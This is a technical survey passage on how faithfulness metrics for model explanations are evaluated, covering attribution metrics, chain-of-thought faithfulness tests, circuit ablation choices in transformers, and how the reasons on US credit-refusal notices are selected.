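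They compared the soft metrics with normalised versions of the originals, which divide each drop in the score by the drop from blanking the entire text:

$$\text{NC} = \frac{\max(0,\, s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R}))}{\max(0,\, s(x)-s(b))}, \qquad \text{NS} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\, s(x)-s(x_R))}{\max(0,\, s(x)-s(b))}.$$

Higher values are better for both. Zhao and Aletras paired random attributions with attributions from five methods, including attention and integrated gradients, on four tasks. The table gives the diagnosticity of each metric.

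| Task | Normalised comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness | Normalised sufficiency | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| Abstracts of medical trials | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| News articles | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

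The soft metrics do better in six of the eight comparisons, but three of the four averages are below one half. If there were no ties, such an average would mean the metric ranked random numbers above real explanations more than half the time.

Ties are possible here too, because the formulas replace a negative drop with zero. Two explanations tie if removing either one's words never lowers the score. Zhao and Aletras do not report how often this happens. If ties counted as half, a diagnosticity of $D$ would rise to one half only if ties made up a share $1-2D$ of all pairs. That share is 8% for soft sufficiency, 21% for normalised comprehensiveness and 30% for normalised sufficiency. Ties could easily explain why soft sufficiency falls below one half, but they would have to be common to explain the other two results.

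The explanations may also have been poor. DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input. In one medical abstract, the words it ranked highest included repeated mentions of the same drug and several prepositions. Removing these words gave a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.81, while removing randomly chosen words gave 0.85. Zhao and Aletras suggest that the random words were more varied and so sometimes carried more information.

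With BERT, Chan and colleagues measured a diagnosticity of 75% for comprehensiveness on film-review sentences and 74% on news. Zhao and Aletras got 41% and 42% with the same type of network on the same two datasets. Normalisation can't explain the difference, because it divides both values in a pair by the same number. However, the studies used different explanation methods, and Zhao and Aletras set negative drops to zero. Diagnosticity therefore depends on the explanations and the model as well as the metric, so a figure from one study may not apply to another.

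The improvement from soft metrics may also come partly from the effect of scale that Huang and Chan corrected. An attribution of 1 for every word doesn't show which words matter, yet it gets a perfect value of 1 on both soft metrics. Zhao and Aletras describe a news article in which integrated gradients gave every word a similar attribution. Integrated gradients got 0.997 and 0.962 on the soft metrics, against 0.003 and 0.315 for random numbers, while the original metrics hardly separated integrated gradients from random numbers. Zhao and Aletras regard this as a strength of the soft metrics, but attributions close to 1 for every word would produce the same result.

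### What beating random explanations proves

Random attributions differ from real ones in more than faithfulness. Real attributions for a sentiment classifier usually give high scores to words such as "amazingly", while random ones favour no particular words. A measure that counted emotional words among the top-ranked ones would therefore have high diagnosticity without using the model at all. So would agreement with human annotations, which measures plausibility. A metric that can't score real explanations above random ones has a problem, but a metric that passes this test may still be measuring something other than faithfulness.

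Even a valid metric may fail when the candidates are close. Suppose a metric's value is an explanation's true faithfulness plus normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. For two explanations whose faithfulness differs by $\Delta$, the chance of ranking them correctly is

$$D(\Delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the metric is right about 77% of pairs with a random explanation, it is right about only 56% of pairs whose difference is a fifth as large. Someone comparing two methods over a thousand inputs can live with that, because independent errors average out. An auditor with one refused applicant cannot average anything.

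A harder test would compare two explanations that both look reasonable, but the tester would need to know, independently of the metric, which one is true of the model.

### Editing a model's knowledge

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by editing the facts a language model uses to answer questions. They study explanations in words, for which random text would not test a metric. For example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer, then ask both whether she is a singer. Both should answer no, but "she is a researcher" is the faithful explanation for the first and "she is a lawyer" for the second.

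*Causal diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which the metric gives the faithful explanation the higher value. For an edited model $M$, with $e_i$ the explanation that fits it and $e'_i$ the one that fits the other version,

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[F_M(e_i) > F_M(e'_i)\big].$$

Ties count as half, so an uninformative metric gets about 0.5. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models simply by stating the new facts in the prompt, and wrote or generated the explanations to match. They used four tasks:

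- *Fact checking* uses questions like the one about Rihanna.
- *Analogy* asks, for instance, which country is to Paris as Greece is to Athens. If the edit moves a country's capital to another city, the model can no longer reason from capitals, but it can still reason that each city is in its country.
- *Object counting* might ask how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. An edit that turns countertops into fruits and grapes into furniture leaves the answer at two.
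- *Multi-hop reasoning* has 200 questions that need several facts, one of which changes without affecting the answer.

Some of the metrics apply to explanations given after the answer. Simulatability tests whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer. CC-SHAP tests whether the same input words contribute to the answer and to the explanation, and it also works for a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The other metrics apply to chains of thought. They change the reasoning and measure how far the answer's probability falls. Early answering cuts the reasoning short, the filler tokens test replaces it with dots, and adding mistakes inserts an error. In these three tests, a fall counts in the explanation's favor, on the assumption that faithful reasoning should matter to the answer. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, so a fall counts against the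 explanation.

The table gives causal diagnosticity for two models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and then Gemma 2 with 9 billion.

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
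| Early answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Filler tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |

Filler tokens is the only metric that is significantly better than chance on every task with both models. Most of its advantage comes from measuring the change in probability. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, its result for Qwen on fact checking dropped from 0.83 to 0.50.

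A short calculation shows what filler tokens responds to. Let $s(e)$ be the probability of the answer after explanation $e$, and $s(f)$ its probability after the filler. The metric is $s(e) - s(f)$. If the same filler replaces both explanations and the answer is the same, then

$$F(e) - F(e') = \big[s(e) - s(f)\big] - \big[s(e') - s(f)\big] = s(e) - s(e').$$

The filler's effect cancels out, so the metric gives a higher score to whichever explanation makes the model more confident. Zaman and Srivastava tried such a version, with one short filler in place of the whole explanation. Qwen's result on fact checking rose to 0.948 and was the same for dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs and paragraph marks, as the cancellation implies. In this test, then, the filler tokens metric mostly detects whether an explanation agrees with the facts in the prompt. It does not show that the model used the explanation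 to reach its answer.

The labels are also less certain for a chain of thought than for an explanation given after the answer. A model that reads "she is a lawyer" just before answering may base its answer on that sentence regardless of the edit, which would make the supposedly unfaithful explanation faithful.

### Whether the edits worked, and whether they are typical

To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava compared the two explanations' *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely a text is according to the model. The faithful explanation should have the lower perplexity. It did in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. The analogy results, including CC-SHAP's 0.94, are therefore hard to interpret.

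Perplexity is a lenient check when the new fact is in the prompt, because the faithful explanation repeats the prompt's words, which by itself lowers its perplexity. A stricter check would be to ask the model other questions whose answers should change with the edit. Zaman and Srivastava point to such tests for other edited models, but building them for these tasks would have taken substantial effort.

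They also repeated the experiment with explanations that the model wrote itself, with larger models, and with MEMIT, a method that edits facts by changing a model's weights. The table shows the results for filler tokens with versions of Qwen 2.5.

| Set-up | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, 7 billion parameters | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
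| Edited weights | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | not tested |
| Model's own explanations | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
| Instruction-tuned, 7 billion | 0.578 | 0.934 | 0.663 | 0.640 |
| Instruction-tuned, 72 billion | 0.538 | 0.218 | 0.903 | 0.678 |

Failed edits may explain the fall to 0.498 on fact checking, where MEMIT's success rate was much lower, but not the fall on object counting, where the perplexity check favoured MEMIT. With the model's own explanations, the filler tokens metric was close to chance on every task, and paraphrasing ranked first. Those explanations often didn't reflect the edit in the analogy and counting tasks, so the labels there are unreliable, but the edits had worked well on fact checking. Zaman and Srivastava found that few of the overall differences between set-ups were statistically significant. Even so, the figures give no reason to expect a metric's result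 on one edited model to hold for another.

Editing a model by stating a false fact in the prompt leaves its weights unchanged, so the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. Most explanations that need checking concern models with no such planted conflict. A fact edited into the weights is closer to ordinary knowledge, but this method only handles simple facts with a subject, a relation and an object, so the multi-hop task is missing from that row.

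### Reasoning whose steps are known

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, design tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have computed. This lets them label its chain of thought as faithful or not without editing. Their benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 labelled chains from 10 models on 13 tasks. Most of the metrics they tested performed close to chance, and performance was worse on longer chains.

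The best metric for whole chains reached an AUROC of 0.70, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with ties counting as half. AUROC resembles diagnosticity, except that the two chains usually answer different questions. This makes the test harder but more relevant to an overseer who must decide whether to rely on a single chain. For individual steps, the best result was 0.59, from a different metric. Neither metric did well in the other's setting, and both required a lot of computation. The labels still depend on tasks that expose their intermediate steps, which loan decisions and medical diagnoses rarely do.

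Without such labels, disagreement between metrics is hard to resolve. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) examined a common test in which a hint is added to the prompt, and the reasoning counts as unfaithful if the hint affects the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. Many of the chains that failed this test were faithful according to other metrics, more than half of them for some models. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained three models to do better on one metric at a time. Among metrics that involve altering the text the model reads, improving one did not always improve the others.

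Most of the models in the editing experiments were small, and results on them may overstate how well the metrics work elsewhere. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning in individual answers and found detection harder in knowledge-intensive fields and with more advanced models.

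## The same problem with explanations of a model's internal parts

Some explanations describe a model's internal parts instead of its inputs or its written reasoning. Most current language models are *transformers*, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. A *circuit* is a small set of these components and their connections that supposedly carries out a particular task.

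A circuit is much like a rationale made of internal parts, and researchers test it in the same two ways. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives, or they ablate the circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures both against a fully ablated model. Let $m(C)$ be the model's performance on the task when only the components in $C$ work normally, with $M$ for all components and $\emptyset$ for none. Then

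$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)} .$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. As with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, one test would be enough if the components contributed additively, but in real models they interact.

### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

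*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers make when they ablate parts of a transformer.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or learned features |
| What to ablate | Nodes (a component's whole output), edges (what one component passes to one other), or complete paths from input to output |
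| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, the component's mean activation, or its activation on another prompt (resampling) |
| Token positions | Every position, or only those the circuit doesn't use |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal prompt, or restore it in an altered one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything else |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

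Their main example is a circuit in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. After "When Ana and Tom left the office, Tom gave a coat to", the model should predict "Ana". Wang and colleagues had identified a circuit for this task by hand in an earlier study. To test it, they ablated all other nodes and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. If $D_M(x)$ is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one in the full model, and $D_C(x)$ is the same difference with only the circuit intact, the score is

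$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[D_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[D_M(x)]} \times 100\% .$$

Wang and colleagues obtained 87% with a test that used mean replacement and distinguished between token positions. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit differently.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower |
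| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one. The result for edges is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions. In the version of the test that best matches their hypothesis, the circuit favors the correct name over the wrong one more strongly than the whole model does.

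The last row of the table involves no change to the model. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. A prompt on which the full model barely prefers one name over the other can produce a very large percentage, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands. Even without those outliers, the scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual examples. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which this circuit differed most from the full model, and found large differences even on ordinary prompts from the task.

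### How the ablation defines the task

The value that replaces a component's output plays the same role as the baseline for input features. Replacing the output with zero removes everything the component contributes. Replacing it with its mean across prompts or a value resampled from another prompt removes only what varies between the prompts and keeps what they have in common, such as the information that a name should come next.

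Miller and colleagues show the consequence with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known algorithm. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the characters. Resampling leaves this information intact because positions are the same for every string, so the edge looks unnecessary. It looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information. An earlier study had searched for the circuit with resampling but checked the result against the edges needed under zero ablation, and its three search algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both the search and the check, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

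They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a task on its own, because the type of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, while mean ablation is appropriate if the circuit only has to choose the right name.

In another example from Miller and colleagues, a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B helps recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, but with resampling the circuit was right 0% of the time. Every replacement came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so the ablated components supplied evidence for a wrong answer. Resampling here tests whether the circuit can overcome contrary evidence, whereas mean ablation tests whether it can work without help from those components. Miller and colleagues note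 that the result doesn't refute the original research, which only aimed to find where the recall happens.

This argument fits some of the six choices better than others. A circuit described as a set of edges should be tested on edges, and different replacement values can correspond to different questions. But nobody wants to know how a circuit performs when the mean comes from too few prompts. In a blog post of the same title, Miller and colleagues report that a mean over about four prompts is enough to reproduce the 87%, and they suspect that such noisy means push the model towards particular wrong names. In the three-part description of a metric, the replacement value belongs to the choice of comparisons, which can be part of the claim, while the noise in the mean is measurement error.

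The choice of replacement can even reverse the result. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes a circuit for refusing requests. With a soft replacement taken from counterfactual prompts, the circuit recovers 85% of the model's tendency to refuse. Under a harder ablation, the same circuit tends to comply. A score limited to between 0 and 1 would hide this reversal by showing it as 0.

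### Backup components and shared components

Interactions between components cause the same trouble as interactions between features. Some attention heads in GPT-2 are backups that do little until another head fails, like the second problem at the OR bank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well two rankings find these backups in the name task. The figures below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

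| Ranking | Lowest of four replacement values | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.60 (zero) | 0.75 (mean) |
| Effect conditional on other ablations | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The second ranking is better and depends less on the replacement value. On this task, at least, some of the apparent sensitivity to the replacement value came from a test that couldn't detect the interaction.

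A circuit can also pass an ablation test without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. Ablating a task's circuit usually reduced accuracy more than ablating random components of the same kinds. But ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one discovery method and 5.4 for the other. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which seem to be necessary for almost everything the models do. Li and Subramani mostly used zero ablation, but their conclusions also held with mean ablation.

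The two discovery methods also disagreed. One adapts integrated gradients to internal components, and the other passes relevance back from the output, one layer at a time. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of all the components that appeared in either, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

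### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

One response is to train models whose circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

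Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the model's error below a fixed level, with every other node fixed at its mean activation over the training data. The nodes are individual neurons and channels, which are much smaller units than attention heads. At the same level of error, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the reverse test, deleting a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

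Their best evidence comes from correctly predicting a surprising failure of the unaltered model. This test doesn't use ablation, so it avoids most of the doubts about replacement values. One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If this description is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

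Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation against three objections. The first is that it creates unnatural activations. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes, in which case unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than help it. The second is that its effects are unpredictable. They expect the extra variance to make circuits look worse on average. The third is that it removes variation the model needs, and the reverse test partly checks for this.

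They also prefer the mean to resampling from paired prompts, because resampling can leave out part of a circuit. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so resampling never changes the name, and the nodes that copy it appear irrelevant.

### A stricter test

*Causal scrubbing*, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests what each node means as well as which nodes matter. It has two conditions:

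- If two activations of a node supposedly mean the same thing, swapping them should not change the result. For example, a node that detects even numbers should work equally well with its activation from any other even number.
- An irrelevant node should be replaceable with any activation it has on the training data, instead of only the mean.

The circuits in the sparse models did not fully meet these conditions. To test the first condition, Gao and colleagues restricted each node to two values, roughly "on" and "off". The circuits still worked on some tasks but not on others. One reason is that some nodes distinguish more than two cases, such as being outside a list, inside a list, or inside a nested list. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

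Gao and colleagues say that safety guarantees based on interpretability would require a procedure for checking that an explanation is faithful. They think full confidence will ultimately need some form of causal scrubbing. Their method also can't yet be used on the models that most need oversight, because the sparse models it relies on take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

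A replication casts doubt on the argument that unnatural activations seldom help. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and applied the same kind of search. He invented a nonsense task in which the word "is" should follow a sentence about a man and "when" should follow one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned it. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Even if unnatural activations may usually do harm, the search can pick out the rare ones that help, because it keeps whichever combination of ablations gives a low error.

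Drori also found nodes that changed their meaning once the rest of the model was removed. In another task, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people. The search used only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's pronoun. On sentences about two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the 77 circuits from different random starts gave it almost none, so they used a rule that the full model didn't.

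Drori used zero ablation for most of this work because it gave smaller circuits, and he acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. The results are therefore stronger evidence against searching for the smallest circuit than against the circuits Gao and colleagues published. Drori considers causal scrubbing promising but possibly too strict. A commenter on his post suggests ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the irrelevant nodes, so that the search can't rely on one convenient combination.

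### SHAP on features from a sparse autoencoder

Attribution methods can also explain a model's internal features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2.

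They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They computed attributions for both classifiers and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. Then they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table gives rank correlations between the attributions and these changes, ignoring signs in the size columns and keeping them in the direction columns.

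| Attribution | Size, linear | Direction, linear | Size, small network | Direction, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Classifier's weights | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.01 | no sign |

The first three methods must agree for the linear classifier. For the small network, their rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, and all their correlations with the measured effects were lower. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement among attribution methods is not evidence of faithfulness.

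The near-zero results for direction have a simpler explanation than a failure of SHAP. For the linear classifier, the average SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is its weight, $\bar{x}_j$ its average over the explained sentences and $\mu_j$ its average over 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the two averages differ only by chance, and chance largely decides the sign of $\Phi_j$. Averaging exact Shapley values has the same effect for any classifier, because exchanging the explained and background sentences reverses every sign. The classifier's weights don't have this problem, which probably explains their much better result for direction. SHAP values for single sentences had small positive correlations with the direction of the effects, about 0.1.

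The correlations for size are also hard to interpret. Features with larger activations tend to have larger differences between the two averages by chance, and Xie and Al-Moubayed also increased those features by more. The correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 may therefore partly reflect the scale of the features.

The study provides little evidence about nonlinearity. The correlations for size are almost the same for the two classifiers, so there is no sign that explaining a nonlinear classifier made the match worse. But the attributions describe the classifiers, while the effects come from GPT-2, which is nonlinear in both cases. Even for the linear classifier, where SHAP is exact, the correlation is only 0.26. It could be low because a classifier uses features that accompany positive reviews but have little influence on GPT-2's next word. Changing one feature at a time also can't show how features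 interact. Testing the effect of nonlinearity would require explaining GPT-2's own output and changing features in groups.

### The same output through other internal paths

When an input is altered, a model can still reach its original output by a different internal route, which Zhang and McMillan (2025) call *pathway rerouting* in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They produced heatmaps for image classifiers by directly optimising the insertion metric, then tested whether the high scores depended on the internal parts that had supported the original prediction.

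For each image, they removed channels, the network's internal feature detectors, from a late layer. They always took the one that lowered the probability of the predicted class most, and stopped when that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test without those channels. If $A$ is the normal insertion score and $A_{-S}$ the score without the set of channels $S$, the surviving share is

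$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A} .$$

A high $\rho$ suggests that the score came from other channels. The table gives results for one classifier, VGG16, on ImageNet photographs.

| Heatmap | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Surviving share $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.39 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.79 |
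| Optimised, with a limit on internal changes | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.36 |

The optimised heatmaps had by far the best insertion scores, but those scores hardly depended on the original channels. Removing the same number of random channels left all methods' scores almost unchanged, so damage to the network doesn't by itself explain the low $\rho$ of the other heatmaps. The optimisation could also make an all-black picture produce a requested class in at least 93% of attempts on every network tested. For the last row, Zhang and McMillan blocked optimisation steps that moved internal activations further from their original values. This removed most of the rerouting but also much of the gain in insertion.

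The optimised heatmaps' deletion score was already a warning sign, because it was the worst of any method on these photographs. As with the edge detector, a second metric revealed a problem that had raised the score on the first.

Whether rerouting makes an explanation wrong depends on what the explanation claims. Suppose a credit model receives only an applicant's debt and still refuses the application, but does so through neurons that respond to missing income. It is correct to claim that the debt figure is sufficient for a refusal under this test, but it would be wrong to tell the applicant that the model reached its original decision in the same way.

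Zhang and McMillan's check also depends on an ablation. They set channels to zero because using the mean sometimes produced values of $\rho$ above 1, and they acknowledge that zeros can create unnatural internal states. On a vision transformer, where they masked image patches instead of channels, the optimised heatmaps had a $\rho$ of 0.45, compared with 0.46 and 0.47 for two established methods. The check therefore failed to separate the optimised heatmaps from the established methods, although the black-picture test still did.

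Tools for tracing circuits can show computations that the model doesn't perform. A cross-layer transcoder is a substitute network trained to reproduce a model's MLP outputs from more interpretable features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests one on a toy model whose logical steps are known. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which matches the model's behaviour but hides how the model produces it.

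## Reasons for refusing credit and the choice of a metric by purpose

To choose between two metrics that test different claims, we have to decide which claim an explanation is supposed to make. For most uses of attributions, this has not been written down. Refusals of credit in the United States are an exception because the law describes what the explanation must contain and why, so they are a good case for testing how far a purpose can determine the choice of metric.

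### What a refusal notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender who refuses credit to disclose the principal reasons. In its official interpretation of the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons, but thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

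Shanklin and colleagues quote another comment in the interpretation, under which a lender with a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored and may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. Lenders often tick reasons on a printed form, but ticking the closest one is not enough. According to Appendix C of the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

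Congress required these notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve their application or correct an error in it.

In 2022, the CFPB stated that this duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much of its other guidance, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal did not change the statute or the official interpretation. In April 2026, the bureau published a rule amending Regulation B, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes. The rule abolishes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. None of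 these changes concerns refusal notices, and the copy of Appendix C on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 24 August, still contains the notice requirement.

The 2026 rule may make accurate notices more important, because it leaves less evidence from lending outcomes. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau will no longer use statistical analyses of those outcomes to identify discrimination. Treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic remains illegal, and the notices mainly target this kind of discrimination.

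### Dividing the gap between the applicant and an approved profile

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision, and the company later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start from a model that predicts the probability of default and refuses anyone above a threshold. Their score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. The procedure has four steps:

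1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Subtract the reference's score from the applicant's.
3. Divide the difference among the factors by Shapley values, giving every absent factor the reference's value.
4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

A credit model often has several features that measure nearly the same thing, such as the number of late accounts and the amount overdue. Replacing only one of them can create an out-of-distribution input, so Nair and colleagues treat strongly correlated features as one factor and replace them together.

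They demonstrate the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers with ten inputs grouped into five factors. The model is a neural network constrained so that, for example, more late payments never lower the predicted risk. It refuses applicants whose predicted probability of default exceeds 25%. The reference is the 75th percentile of each input, with credit age reversed so that higher always means riskier where the direction is known. Its predicted probability of default is 1.6%. The table gives the contributions for two refused applicants and each contribution's share of the total difference.

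| Factor | Applicant at 29.4% | Applicant at 85.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Credit age | 1.93 (59%) | 1.79 (30%) |
| Credit inquiries | 1.17 (36%) | 0 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.48 (76%) |
| Balances | 0.13 (4%) | −0.33 (−6%) |
| Utilisation of credit | 0.02 (1%) | −0.02 (0%) |

The first applicant's notice would list credit age and inquiries, and the second's would list late payments and credit age. If the ten inputs are not grouped, the second applicant's two largest contributions are both measures of late payment, at 31% and 29%, and credit age comes third at 26%. A notice with room for two reasons would then list only late payments.

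Grouping makes the notice more informative here, but it may not always fit the regulation. Under Appendix C, a lender that considers bank references and other credit references distinct factors should treat them separately. A lender whose model takes the number of late accounts and the amount overdue as two inputs arguably considers them distinct factors too.

### A requirement that leaves choices open

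Nair and colleagues do not present their procedure as a faithfulness metric, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it contains one. Suppose the notice $N$ names $k$ of the factors. Choosing the $k$ largest contributions gives the same result as choosing the notice with the highest value of

$$\operatorname*{corr}_{D}\Big(s(x)-s(x_{\setminus D}),\; \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\Big),$$

where $D$ is a random set of factors replaced by the reference's values. This is a variant of faithfulness correlation. It rewards a notice if the score tends to fall further when more of the named factors are in the replaced set. The sets are not equally likely. With $m$ factors, the probability of drawing $D$ is proportional to $1/\big[\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)\big]$, which favours sets with very few or nearly all of the factors. A bank using the procedure has therefore already chosen a metric, whether or not it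 has considered any others.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that what could justify the choice of a metric depends on why metrics disagree. People may hold rival concepts of faithfulness, just as they dispute what "fairness" means. They may share a concept but specify it differently for different uses. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use imperfect instruments.

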